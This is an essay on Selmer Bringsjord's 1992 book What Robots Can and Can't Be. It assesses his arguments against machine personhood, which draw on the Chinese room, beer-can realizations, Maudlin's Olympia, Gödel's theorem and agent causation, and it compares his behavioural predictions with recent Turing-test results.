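# Selmer Bringsjord's What Robots Can and Can't Be (1992) and its case against robot persons

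## The book's two claims: robots will act like persons but will not be persons

*What Robots Can and Can't Be* is a book on the philosophy of artificial intelligence by Selmer Bringsjord, an American philosopher and AI researcher, published by Kluwer in 1992. Its two main claims, as Bringsjord (1994) states them in *Precis of What Robots Can and Can't Be*, are that AI will go on producing machines that can pass stronger and stronger versions of the Turing Test, and that the attempt to build a machine that is a person will inevitably fail. Many people hold only one of these claims. Enthusiasts tend to think that a machine that talked and acted like a person would be one, while sceptics often expect machines to fall short in behaviour too.

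Bringsjord took his doctorate in philosophy at Brown University in 1987, with a thesis called "The Failure of Computationalism". His supervisor was Roderick Chisholm, best known for his work on knowledge and free will. Bringsjord then worked at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, where he later directed an AI laboratory. According to a profile from Aarhus University, he has spent much of his time engineering ever-smarter machines, but claims to have deduced in his "armchair" time that the human mind will always be superior to them.

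A *person* here means a being with the mental life that humans normally have, including consciousness, free choice and self-knowledge. It does not mean a member of the human species or a legal person, such as a company. The computer scientist William Rapaport pointed out in *How minds can be computational systems* (1998) that Bringsjord does not define the word. The omission weakens his case less than one might expect, because each of his arguments relies on only one feature that persons have.

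An *automaton* is an abstract machine that moves between states by fixed rules. The standard example is the Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. A finite table determines what it does next for each combination of state and symbol. Turing machines can calculate anything an ordinary computer program can.

*Computationalism* is the family of views on which minds or persons are, or can be produced by, computation. In a 1998 paper, which Rapaport quotes, Bringsjord broke it into five propositions:

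- A function is effectively computable if and only if a Turing machine can compute it.
- Persons are Turing machines.
- The Turing Test is valid.
- Computationalists will succeed in building persons.
- Computationalists will succeed in building things that pass the Turing Test.

Rapaport accepts all five, with a small reservation about the second. Bringsjord accepts the fifth and denies the fourth, so he must hold that something could pass the test without being a person.

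The Turing Test comes from a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. A judge converses with a machine and a human without seeing either, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes Turing's prediction that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this prediction was separate from the test's criterion, though people often treat the figure as the pass mark. Turing's criterion was whether judges would be wrong as often as they are in a parlour game where a man pretends to be a woman.

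The *Person Building Project*, finally, is Bringsjord's name for the attempt by AI and cognitive science to build a machine that is a person.

### The shape of the negative case

Bringsjord promises his readers careful deductive arguments, and most of the ones against person building fit a single mould:

1. Persons have a certain property.
2. No automaton can have that property.
3. So persons are not automata.
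4. If persons are not automata, the Person Building Project will fail.
5. So the Person Building Project will fail.

Line 3 follows from 1 and 2, since a thing cannot both have a property and lack it. It is the negation of PERAUT, Bringsjord's label for the thesis that persons are automata. Nearly all the philosophical work is in finding a property that makes both 1 and 2 believable, and Bringsjord tries several in the later chapters: understanding (after the philosopher John Searle), consciousness, a capacity that Gödel's theorem supposedly reveals, free will, and a kind of infallible introspection. Before that, he spends a chapter attacking five arguments for person building, including those of the philosophers John Pollock and David Cole.

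Bringsjord's introduction has a section headed "The Cluster Approach", and the book makes its case through several arguments. A reader who rejects the Gödel argument could still accept the free will argument, which has its own premises. But every argument in the cluster needs line 4, so a successful objection to that line would undermine them all.

### Sherlock Holmes, Silver Blaze and a program that writes stories

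Bringsjord develops the book's positive claim, that robots will act like persons, mainly in the fourth chapter, "What Robots Can Be". One part of the chapter covers Sherlock Holmes and expert systems, and another covers computer-generated fiction. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as explicit facts and if-then rules and draws conclusions from them. Detective work is a good test of expert systems because Holmes presents his method as pure deduction.

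Bringsjord takes up "Silver Blaze", the Conan Doyle story in which a racehorse vanishes from its stable at night and its trainer is found dead on the moor. He uses it to produce what the publisher calls an "algorithm-sketch" for solving murder mysteries. The story's famous clue is that the stable dog did nothing in the night. The argument is that dogs always bark at strangers and this dog did not bark, so the visitor was not a stranger. When the premises are written as logical formulas, the conclusion follows in one mechanical step, which software could perform long before 1992.

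The trouble is where the premises come from. Bringsjord returned to the same case in a book he wrote in 2000 with David Ferrucci of IBM, and the philosopher Ronald de Sousa (2000), in a review of *Artificial Intelligence and Literary Creativity*, objected that most of Holmes's "deductions" are really inductions, or rest on earlier and often dubious ones, such as the rule about dogs. Neural networks, he added, are good at exactly that kind of learning from examples. There is also a step before the premises. Holmes has to notice that a silence is evidence at all, and a rule-based program will do so only if someone has thought to give it a rule about things that fail to happen. (The trainer's killer turns out to be the horse. A program that worked through a list of human suspects would never close the case.)

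Bringsjord and Ferrucci stuck with logic anyway. They argued that if a robot detective succeeded but nobody could restate its reasoning in logical terms, we could not understand its success and would learn nothing from it about how detectives work. De Sousa compared this to looking for lost keys under the lamp because the light is better there. It would be a pity if brains worked in a way too complex to follow in detail, but that is no reason to think they don't.

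The other part of the chapter concerns fiction. Bringsjord, who had published a novel, *Soft Wars*, the year before, describes his own "mechanical" approach to writing and discusses the philosophical side of computerized story generation. The 2000 book presents a working story generator called Brutus, whose first version writes about betrayal. The book defines betrayal by necessary and sufficient conditions on the actions, goals and beliefs of the betrayer and the betrayed. The program picks an instance of the theme as its starting situation, simulates the characters' actions with production rules to get a plot, expands the plot with a story grammar, and produces the sentences. Under one rule, roughly, if the chair of a thesis committee asks a member to sign the thesis and the request is still pending, the member answers and signs.

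De Sousa reprinted a sample story. Dave Striver, a doctoral student, needs three signatures on his dissertation, and Professor Hart has promised him one. At the defence, two examiners sign, but Hart sits motionless. Later, Hart sits alone in his office, saddened by Dave's failure, and tries to think of ways to help him. De Sousa found the results "quite impressive" and saw no reason to dispute the authors' claim that this was the most advanced story generator in the world. He also noticed that the interest was "canned", because people had chosen betrayal as an interesting theme and the program developed the story from it.

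Bringsjord and Ferrucci would hardly have minded, since they say openly that they believe human literary creativity lies beyond computation and that they aim for "the appearance of creativity". They argue that creating something requires producing something new, that algorithms produce nothing new, and that machines only carry out algorithms, so no machine is creative. De Sousa replied that by this standard no ordinary mathematical proof could be creative, and that the argument assumes, without saying so, that humans are not carrying out algorithms when they create. He seems right on both counts. The argument uses "new" to mean both "not already implied by the starting point", which rules out every proof, and "not known to anybody before", which doesn't stop computers from producing something new.

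In a 2022 interview for the Mind Matters podcast, Bringsjord made the milder point that most of what we praise as intelligent in humans, including creativity, corresponds to no *known* algorithm that is guaranteed to work. Even if so, a machine could be creative through an algorithm that nobody designed for that purpose, and a trained neural network is roughly such an algorithm.

### The robot that could prove which pill it took

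In 2015 Bringsjord's laboratory took on a subject closer to his negative arguments, with a test for self-consciousness. Its robot program Cogito could already pass the mirror test, in which a creature must work out from its reflection that it has a mark on its forehead. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had proposed a harder test. Three robots each get one pill from a set of five, of which three do nothing and two make the robot that takes them unable to speak. Two robots get these dumbing pills and the third, R3, gets a placebo. The tester asks which pill each received and requires a proof of the answer. At first, none of the robots has enough information to answer. But a robot that says "I don't know" and registers that it has said so now has evidence that it did not get a dumbing pill.

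Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues, in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, staged this with three Nao robots, small commercial humanoids. A tap on a sensor in the head stood in for the pill, and the researchers had muted two of the three. The tester's question started a theorem prover, which looked for a proof that the robot had not taken a dumbing pill. The prover failed for all three, and each robot tried to say "I don't know". Only one made a sound. That robot's program registered the utterance, added it to the stored facts and ran the prover again. This time the prover found a proof, and the robot said that it now knew the answer.

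The proof is short:

1. Whoever takes a dumbing pill says nothing at any later time.
2. I said "I don't know" after the pills went round.
3. So I did not take a dumbing pill.

This is the same inference as the one about the stable dog, except that it starts from a sound instead of a silence. It looks like self-consciousness because of the word "I" in line 2, which the engineers supplied. They did not model hearing in the version they ran in a simulated world. Instead, the program gave the prover a formula stating, in the first person, that R3 had spoken, and a human typed the question in again. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge this and say that low-level perception was not their focus. But an onlooker would be impressed mostly by the robot recognising its own voice, and the logic starts only after that recognition.

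Bringsjord did not think he had built a self-conscious robot, and the paper includes a disclaimer to that effect. He holds that true self-consciousness requires phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it feels like to be the creature, and that no mere machine can have it. In his view, all such robots are "zombies" in the philosopher's sense, which behave as if conscious but have no conscious experience, though engineers can build zombies that pass tests. He allows that some of his co-authors may disagree. In his approach, which he calls Psychometric AI, engineers replace the question of whether a robot can be self-conscious with whether it can pass a definite test of self-consciousness, and then build a robot to pass that test.

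Bringsjord can therefore build these machines and deny that they are persons without contradicting himself. But if a zombie could pass any behavioural test, no laboratory result can count for or against his claim that robots will not be persons, and the claim rests entirely on philosophical arguments.

### The Blade Runner prediction and the record since

The claim about behaviour, by contrast, could turn out to be false. At the start of the book, Bringsjord wrote that he thought we were heading for a real-life *Blade Runner*, the film in which androids are so lifelike that only an elaborate pupil-scanner, which checks for the normal bodily response to provocative questions, can identify them. He expected this to be "the Age of The Philosopher". Teachers of introductory philosophy like to ask how you know that the person next to you isn't a robot with silicon inside the skull, and he thought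 that question would become "a deadly serious one".

For typed conversation, the first claim has held up well. The best-known evidence is a study that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released in 2025. According to Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026), the journal PNAS published it on 19 May 2026. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the study's transcripts, describes the design. Each of the 284 participants completed eight five-minute rounds. In every round, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with two witnesses, one human and one AI, and then decided which was the human. An AI that interrogators could not tell from a human would be chosen as the human about half the time. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *73% людей не розпізнали ШІ* (2026), lists how often each system was chosen: 73 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 56 percent for Meta's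 Llama 3.1, 23 percent for ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, and 21 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 had been instructed to play a young, very online introvert who used slang and wrote in short, unfinished sentences. Popular AI adds that GPT-5 also passed a version of the test.

GPT-4.5's 73 percent is a clear pass, but it doesn't strictly show that the model was indistinguishable from a human, since a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right nearly three times in four. The interrogators detected a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the human volunteers but drew the wrong conclusion about which was human. Part of what the model had learned was how people *expect* a human to sound.

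Results are more mixed for the "stronger and stronger versions." *Who are you?* (2023) reports a game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a human or a bot. They were right about their partner 68 percent of the time overall and 60 percent of the time when the partner was a bot. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a model that met a preregistered standard for passing in Finnish, a language and culture in which the researchers had expected imitation to be harder. Judges ended with 17 correct verdicts, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Because there were only 36 games, the data are compatible with anything from about -0.3 to 0.36 on the researchers' scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

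Early in 2026, people could still often tell machines from humans by their speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners correctly classified 73 percent of recorded dialogues, and about 84 percent of those between a human and a machine. By October, the American company Tavus was claiming the first pass of a "video Turing test". The Chinese outlet 上观新闻 reported in *AI首次通过“视频图灵测试”，半数人被骗* (2026) that 26 of 54 people took the company's system for a real person in a one-minute video call, compared with 2.4 percent for the previous version. However, the call was short and the company announced the result itself. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest comparison so far, with 72,191 tests across six tasks, from conversation and word association to estimating colours. As the title indicates, the gap between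 humans and machines is narrowing but has not closed.

None of these machines has a body, so the androids of the film remain some way off, but telling machines from humans is already a problem. Software is not yet good at it. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports an experiment in which seven chatbots tried to tell humans from AIs and caught just three AI participants in 98 tests. In *Human or Machine?*, nine AI judges averaged 45 percent on the spoken dialogues, far below the human listeners.

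But this is mostly a problem about fraud and fake accounts, where people want to know whether they are dealing with a human. Bringsjord was concerned with the older problem of other minds. For him, answering the practical question also answers the philosophical one, because if the scanner shows a machine, no person is there. Someone who thinks that machines could be persons would still have to ask whether this machine is one.

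### Harnad's reply: what else do we have to go on?

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad is a careful opponent of that sort. He agrees with Bringsjord that Searle refuted computationalism. He also thinks typed conversation is too weak a test, and prefers his Total Turing Test, in which a robot must match us in everything it does in the world as well as in words. He claims only that if a robot passes, we are no more and no less justified in denying it a mind than in denying other people minds. Harnad (2011) says explicitly that passing does not entail understanding by definition.

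By that standard the results since 2023 don't settle much. In *The Turing Test (draft)*, Harnad imagines a pen-pal who writes to us for a lifetime without ever arousing suspicion, and turns out to be a machine. He says it would be arbitrary to decide then that the pen-pal had never had a mind. Five minutes of conversation in slang is a much weaker test, and in *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) holds that language models completely lack the sensorimotor grounding that connects human words to the things they refer to.

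Bringsjord attacked the test from two sides in *People Are Infinitary Symbol Systems* (1993), part of an exchange with Harnad. One attack is his "argument from serendipity". A program that strings sentences together by an elementary method has a tiny chance of producing all the right replies and fooling the cleverest judge. It would then have passed without being conscious, so passing does not guarantee consciousness. Harnad objected that chimpanzees might type out Shakespeare by chance, and that this would tell us nothing about how Shakespeare did it.

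ELIZA's score helps show what Bringsjord and Harnad each get right. The program understands nothing, yet it won 23 percent of its five-minute contests, so a lucky pass in a single short round is not rare. At that rate, its chance of fooling ten independent judges in a row is about one in 2.4 million. The chance never reaches zero, however many judges it faces, and that is enough for Bringsjord to refute the claim that passing *guarantees* a mind. But Harnad was asking what we should believe about a machine that keeps passing, and luck is a very poor explanation of that.

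Bringsjord's other, deeper objection starts from his reasons for thinking that his wife has a mind. Many of them, he says, concern her human face, her eyes and ears, and a brain much like his own. The Total Turing Test excludes this evidence because it covers only behavior. He is therefore better justified in denying consciousness to a robot that passes than in denying it to her. He also does not think Harnad can fix this by having the test compare brains as well. Requiring a close match would abandon the idea, basic to AI, that minds can exist in other materials. If the match only has to hold at the level of the program, no general method can decide whether two systems that agree on a finite list of inputs are computing the same function.

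Harnad answered that hardly anyone, including, he assumed, the Bringsjords, knows enough about another person's brain to base much on it. This reply is a bit quick, because one can have good grounds for thinking that one's wife has an ordinary human brain without ever having looked. But Bringsjord's example fits poorly with his own forecast. A human face is evidence of a human brain only as long as nothing else has one, and that is no longer true in the world of *Blade Runner*. There, he would need the pupil-scanner before he could treat his wife's face as evidence that she has a human brain.

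## Arguments from understanding, consciousness and Gödel's theorem

Bringsjord first proposes understanding as something that persons have and automata lack, an idea he takes from John Searle. In Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a man who reads no Chinese is shut in a room with a rulebook in English that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to those that come in. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, get sensible answers, and conclude that someone in the room understands the language. But the man doesn't, and he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program. Searle argues that the computer therefore doesn't understand Chinese either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he draws the broader conclusion that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

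Bringsjord has called Searle's Chinese room argument "arguably the 20th century's greatest philosophical polarizer", as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020). *What Robots Can and Can't Be* presents its own variant, the Argument from Jonah, and then three objections to it. Any such variant has to answer the systems reply, which holds that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese but is only one part of a larger system that does. Searle's defenders respond that a man with a good enough memory could run the whole program in his head, without the room or the slips of paper. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* sets out both arguments and sides with the systems reply.

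Having the man memorise the program helps the argument less than it seems to. In *Computation and Consciousness*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin (1989) changes the example from understanding to pain. Suppose someone claims that running a certain program always produces a toothache, and a man in a room runs it by shuffling cards. Nobody expects his tooth to hurt. If the claim is true, there is a toothache, but it belongs to another subject. That subject's experience depends on the shuffling, while the man's depends on his neurons. Searle presupposes that any understanding in the room would be the man's. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had said much the same in reply to Searle, suggesting that the two minds might run on different time scales.

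This reply doesn't depend on where the cards are. If the man shuffles them in his imagination and still finds no Chinese there, that shows only that he doesn't understand it. To conclude that nobody does, Searle needs the further premise that one head holds at most one mind. That premise is sensible for ordinary heads, but this man's head also contains a complete program for somebody else.

### A toothache in beer cans

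The book's next argument has no man in the middle to confuse matters. *Arbitrary realization* means running one program on any materials whatever, however unlike a brain, so long as they go through the right states. Bringsjord gives two versions of his Arbitrary Realization Argument, which in outline goes:

1. If running the right program suffices for consciousness, then anything that runs it is conscious, whatever its materials.
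2. Some things that could run it would plainly not be conscious.
3. So running the right program does not suffice for consciousness.

The first premise is hard to deny, because a system needs few physical properties to run a program. Maudlin contrasts programs with mousetraps. A mousetrap can have many designs, but it must be able to hold a mouse, so a weak photon can't be one. A Turing machine doesn't have to perform a physical task of that kind. It needs at least as many distinguishable physical states as its table has, the ability to read and change its tape, and enough structure to ensure that it *would* respond as the table specifies to whatever is on the tape.

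Old beer cans and windmills, a stock example in these debates, can meet all of these conditions. The cans stand in a very long row, with an upright can counting as 1 and an upside-down can as 0. A windmill drives a trolley along the row, and the trolley carries a wheel with one notch for each state of the program. At each can, levers detect which way up it is. Depending on that and on the wheel's position, they flip the can or leave it, turn the wheel to a new notch, and send the trolley one place left or right. If a one-second toothache takes a trillion steps of the right program, the cans will need nearly 32,000 years at one step per second. A computationalist who thinks the program suffices has to say that something there has a toothache during those years, which the second premise denies.

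The intuition about the cans is natural, but it is hard to find a reason for it. Maudlin, who rejects computational theories of consciousness himself, calls this style of argument "the ploy of funny instantiation" and refuses to use it. He says he may share the intuition but can't think of any reason to give it weight. We can't understand how pulses of water in pipes could give rise to a toothache, but we can't understand how electrical impulses in neurons could either.

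The intuition may also have a psychological explanation. In *The Thought Experiments Are Rigged*, Toni Adleberg argues that we are unlikely to see a system as an agent when we understand it as a mechanism, and that we must see it as an agent before it seems conscious to us. If so, the description of the levers and the trolley leads us to judge that the system is not conscious before we consider any argument. Describing a human brain one ion channel at a time should prompt the same judgment, which we know would be wrong.

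Early commentators on the book disagreed about this. In *Is consciousness necessary to high-level control systems?* (1994), Tirassa assumed that computational systems cannot be conscious and asked what they could do without consciousness. Two other reviews from the same year, one by Marina Brown and Joseph O'Rourke and one by Brian Scholl, have "agnosticism" in their titles.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes the fullest recent case for agnosticism about AI consciousness in *AI and Consciousness* (2026). He lists ten features that a reasonable theorist might consider essential to consciousness. These include unity, meaning that everything you experience at a moment is part of a single larger experience, and access, meaning that experiences are available for reasoning, memory and report. A machine that lacks an essential feature can't be conscious, but he argues that we can't tell which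 features are essential by introspection or by analysing the concept of consciousness, and he doesn't expect science to tell us soon. Expert opinion is also unsettled. In a 2024 survey he cites, 25 percent of 582 AI researchers expected conscious AI within ten years, and 70 percent expected it by 2100. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism about artificial consciousness*, likewise holds that only solid scientific evidence could decide between biological and functional views of consciousness, and that such evidence is hard to get.

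This casts doubt on the word "plainly" in the second premise. The beer cans have whatever unity and access the program gives them. If they lack something essential, it must involve their material, their slowness, or some other feature that the program leaves open, and we don't know whether any of those matters.

Bringsjord could reply that he needs only one system that runs the right program without being conscious, and that there are endless candidates, such as cans, water pipes or a nation of clerks passing notes. But these cases aren't independent. If running the right program is enough for consciousness, all of them are conscious, so someone who doubts the intuition that the cans aren't conscious will doubt it about the clerks for the same reason.

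Still, agnosticism also creates a difficulty for the computationalist. Anyone who gives a one in four chance to the view that the right program suffices must give at least that chance to the toothache in the field. Many people who notice this will lower the first probability instead of raising the second, which isn't unreasonable. The argument can therefore shift opinion, but that is much less than the deductive refutation Bringsjord promised.

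The argument's conclusion also falls short of the one the book needs. If the cans feel nothing, then being conscious takes more than running a program. But it might take running the program *in neurons*, for example, and then a conscious person could still be an automaton, one that is conscious only because it is made of certain materials. So the argument counts against the view that being a person is nothing more than being the right automaton, but not against weaker forms of computationalism.

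### Maudlin's Olympia

Bringsjord ends his chapter on arbitrary realization with a case of Maudlin's, which aims at the same target without any appeal to how silly the materials are. Its name comes from Olympia, the beautiful, silent and supposedly stupid figure in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story "The Sandman". Maudlin sets out to show that three claims, each of which a computationalist about consciousness would want to keep, cannot all be true:

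- **Sufficiency.** For any conscious experience, there is some program and some starting tape such that any machine running that program on that tape has the experience while it runs.
- **Necessity.** Nothing has the experience unless it is performing some nontrivial computation.
- **Supervenience.** What a system experiences over a period depends entirely on its physical activity during that period. So placing an inert object nearby, with no causal effect on the system, makes no difference to what it experiences.

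*Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* begins the construction with an ordinary machine called Klara, which runs the program for a toothache on a particular tape. The computationalist holds that running this program is sufficient for a toothache, so there is one. A second, much simpler machine goes through the same series of states but could not process any other tape, which makes it more like a music box than a computer. The computationalist will call this too trivial to be a computation and, holding that computation is necessary for a toothache, must conclude that there is none.

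We now put a copy of Klara beside each stage of the simple machine, ready to take over if the tape ever differs from the original one. The combination, Olympia, would respond correctly to any input, so it is running the program, and by sufficiency there is a toothache again. But the tape is the original one, so none of the Klaras ever does anything, and the physical activity is exactly what it was before we added them. By supervenience, adding them can't have made any difference, yet by sufficiency it produced a toothache.

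This suits Bringsjord because it doesn't require him to make a judgment about beer cans. He doesn't have to believe in supervenience himself, as long as his opponents do. Maudlin argues that they have to accept something like it, since two physically identical brains must also be computationally identical.

The argument is weakest in its use of the word "activity". A computationalist can say that running a program partly consists in what the machine would do with other inputs, so the Klaras matter even when idle. This reply gives up Maudlin's strong form of supervenience but keeps the weaker claim about identical brains, because a machine with Klaras attached is not physically identical to one without them. It also has the odd consequence that two machines could do precisely the same things for the same five minutes and only one would be in pain, because of equipment that neither used. Maudlin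 finds that incredible, since a pain seems to be complete at the time when someone feels it.

In *Conscious Computations*, Valerie Hardcastle charges Maudlin with confusing an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. One could build on her distinction by saying that only the steps actually performed matter to experience. On that view, if the simple machine really performed those steps, it would have had the toothache from the start, and the Klaras would add nothing.

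Colin Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin's argument does not require the claim, made by some critics of computationalism, that any sufficiently complex object implements any finite-state automaton, so that a rock would be running every such program. Computationalists therefore cannot answer Maudlin just by saying that he is too generous about what counts as a computer. This makes Olympia a stronger objection than the cans. It forces computationalists to revise something, although their position looks able to survive the proposed revision.

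### Lucas, Gödel and the "real problem"

The third argument concerns what people can prove and relies on Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The theorem applies to any formal system F, meaning a set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply, that contains enough basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly if F does not prove G. If F did prove G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is mechanical and F can represent the process in arithmetic. But that 'proof exists' statement amounts to the negation of G, so F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, which means that G is true.

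The philosopher J. R. Lucas published an argument in 1961 that, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, would show that "the human mind is not a Turing machine". Informally:

1. Suppose a certain person is a Turing machine. Then the arithmetic that this person can prove is exactly what some formal system F can prove.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its sentence G.
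3. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the person can prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the first line.

The usual objection is to line 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and a typical system F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. That may be easy for a small textbook system, but this F contains everything the person could ever prove, nobody has written it down, and people sometimes contradict themselves. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. So a mathematician who was a machine could not prove her own system consistent, and mathematicians seem to be in that position.

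Bringsjord treated the Gödelian argument as open to challenge. In *What Robots Can and Can't Be*, he uses some weak objections to refine it and states a new version, then turns to "The Real Problem with the Gödelian Argument" and a section asking whether the argument is dead. Bringsjord (2000) was scathing about the best-known attempt to revive it, by the physicist Roger Penrose. In *A Refutation of Penrose's Godelian Case Against Artificial Intelligence*, he says that Penrose left premises unstated, and that stating them formally reveals a remarkable number of technical faults. At best, he says, Penrose's argument commits one of three fallacies: denying the antecedent (inferring "not q" from "if p then q" and "not p"), assuming its conclusion, or using a term in two senses. He dismisses Penrose's later version as "the same confused refrain" that Lucas began.

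Bringsjord deserves credit for attacking a bad argument for a conclusion he wanted, and he kept looking for other arguments for it. *Artificial Intelligence, the Negative Way and the Computational Status of Persons* (2015) draws on his arguments and his dispute with Lucas to explain why one might call persons "hypermachines", machines that can compute what no Turing machine can.

Gödel himself concluded, more cautiously, that either the mind cannot be mechanized or some mathematical sentences are absolutely undecidable. Peter Koellner, in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, built a formal system for reasoning about truth and absolute provability, the notions on which Penrose's newer argument depends. Gödel's either-or claim is provable in this system, but Penrose's argument is invalid, and neither half of the claim can be proved or refuted. This doesn't rule out a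 better argument in some other system, but it suggests that we won't learn from incompleteness alone which half is true.

### What machines have proved since

Bringsjord's later remarks on mathematics are bolder and easier to test. Mind Matters' *Why Our Minds Can't Really Be Uploaded to Computers* (2020) excerpts a conversation in which the engineer Robert Marks asked him for examples of cognition that no computer could carry out. Bringsjord said that noughts and crosses and checkers are computable. He put conjecture, discovery and confirmation in mathematics, which he called "untouchable", at the top of his list of things that aren't, ahead of Wagner's creativity and human love. His example was Gödel's work on the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the natural numbers but smaller than the real numbers. He liked the example because mathematicians write their results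 down, so anyone can examine them and ask whether a machine could generate something similar. His answer was "flat out, with a ring of iron, no". He also complained that people who promise thinking machines never want to bet on them.

He would have lost such a bet within seven years. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, for points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*.

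OpenAI's model both found the answer and proved it, so it achieved two of the items on the list, discovery and confirmation. The model is a computer program, so whatever it did to find the proof was computation. The conjecture came from a human, so a defender of the 2020 claim might still say that machines can't come up with good conjectures, but that would defend only the first item on the list.

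No single theorem, however brilliant, could show that mathematicians do something beyond computation, because a program that generates every possible string of symbols and checks each one will eventually print every proof that a given formal system allows. The program would be hopelessly slow, but it would still be computing. Only a general task with infinitely many cases can be uncomputable, such as deciding for every program whether it will eventually halt, and nobody has shown that humans can do that. Rapaport makes the related point in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance.

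None of this affects the book's claim about persons. In 1992 Bringsjord expected machines to pass ever stronger behavioural tests, and a judge in such a test could well ask for a proof of something new. In 2020 he proposed a limit on what machines can produce, which his earlier position didn't need and which fits rather badly with it. He can drop that limit and still say that nothing in the computer understood Erdős's conjecture, since the man in Searle's room could, given enough time, have followed the same program with pencil and paper and produced the same disproof without understanding it. In the 2020 conversation he also said that a true *cognitive agent* must have feelings. If he now says that a proof counts as a discovery only if someone consciously made it, written results can no longer settle whether a machine has discovered something, and he must again rely on the arguments about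 consciousness.

His chapter in the collection *Minding the Brain* goes further, arguing that our grasp of mathematical objects shows that persons are non-physical. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture doesn't refute this, because the argument is about what grasping a number is, not what anyone can write down about numbers. But even if numbers are non-physical, the argument needs a further premise to show that whoever grasps them must be non-physical too, since people can think about the past or Sherlock Holmes without being past or fictional themselves.

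## Arguments from free will and introspection

In his last two arguments, Bringsjord claims that persons have free will and a narrow kind of infallibility about their own minds, and that automata lack both.

The free will argument starts from an old dilemma. *Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future, and *indeterminism* is its denial. Suppose Anna is deciding whether to confess to a theft. If determinism is true, events before her birth, which she can't control, already settled what she will do. If her decision is undetermined, she could go either way with the same character, reasons and brain state, so the outcome looks like luck. In both cases, the choice doesn't seem to be up to her.

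*Machine Autonomy II*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, states the puzzle as an argument that free will is impossible, then lists who rejects which premise. Compatibilists hold that people can be free in a deterministic world. Libertarians (in the non-political sense) hold that people can be free if determinism is false, because they can cause their actions without anything causing them to do so.

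This last idea is *agent causation*, in which a person, rather than earlier events in or around that person, causes an event. Botham writes in *Free Will* that the cause of a free act is "not some other event but rather the agent". So when Anna owns up, the cause of her decision is Anna, not a pang of guilt or a burst of activity in her cortex. Chisholm, who supervised Bringsjord's doctorate, was a leading defender of this view. The free will chapter of *What Robots Can and Can't Be* works through the dilemma, states its main argument and then turns to "iterative agent causation".

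Iteration is hard to avoid in any theory of this kind, because one can ask what causes Anna's causing of her decision. If earlier events cause it, her decision is determined, and if nothing does, her decision is a matter of luck. A defender can say that Anna causes it too, but the same question then arises about this further causing, and so on without end. Some endless series are harmless. If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, true that this is true, and so on, without anyone having to do anything. It is less clear that an endless series of causings would be harmless too.

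Agent causation fits easily into the mould of the book's other arguments:

1. Persons sometimes make choices that are up to them.
2. A choice is up to a person only if that person agent-causes it.
3. Whatever an automaton does results from its previous state, its input and its rules.
4. So an automaton agent-causes nothing.
5. So persons are not automata.

Adding a random number generator wouldn't give the automaton free will, since a random choice is no more up to the machine than a choice determined by a rule.

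Line 1 is less secure in this argument than in ordinary life. The course notes ask why we should suppose we aren't following "a sort of biological program" ourselves, produced by evolution and our surroundings. Someone who already thinks persons are automata and accepts lines 2 and 3 can conclude that nobody has this kind of free will.

Compatibilists reject line 2. They can say that Anna's choice is up to her if it comes from her own reasons and nobody forces her, and an automaton might meet that standard. In the most recent PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, almost 60 percent called themselves compatibilists. They could be wrong, but a deductive proof that needs a premise most of the profession rejects will convince few people without a separate argument for that premise.

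Critics also complain that agent causation explains nothing. Anna was the same agent all morning, so why did she own up at noon and not at eleven? If it was because she felt a pang of guilt at noon, an event is the cause again. If there is no answer, the timing looks like luck. Botham, following the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, holds that nothing causes a directly free action in the full sense, but that other things may contribute causally to it. Anna's guilt could be one of these. But its contribution must leave her able to stay silent, and the theory's only explanation of why she spoke instead is Anna herself. A libertarian can fairly reply that nobody has a very good account of how events cause other events either.

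### Christian List and the chess computer

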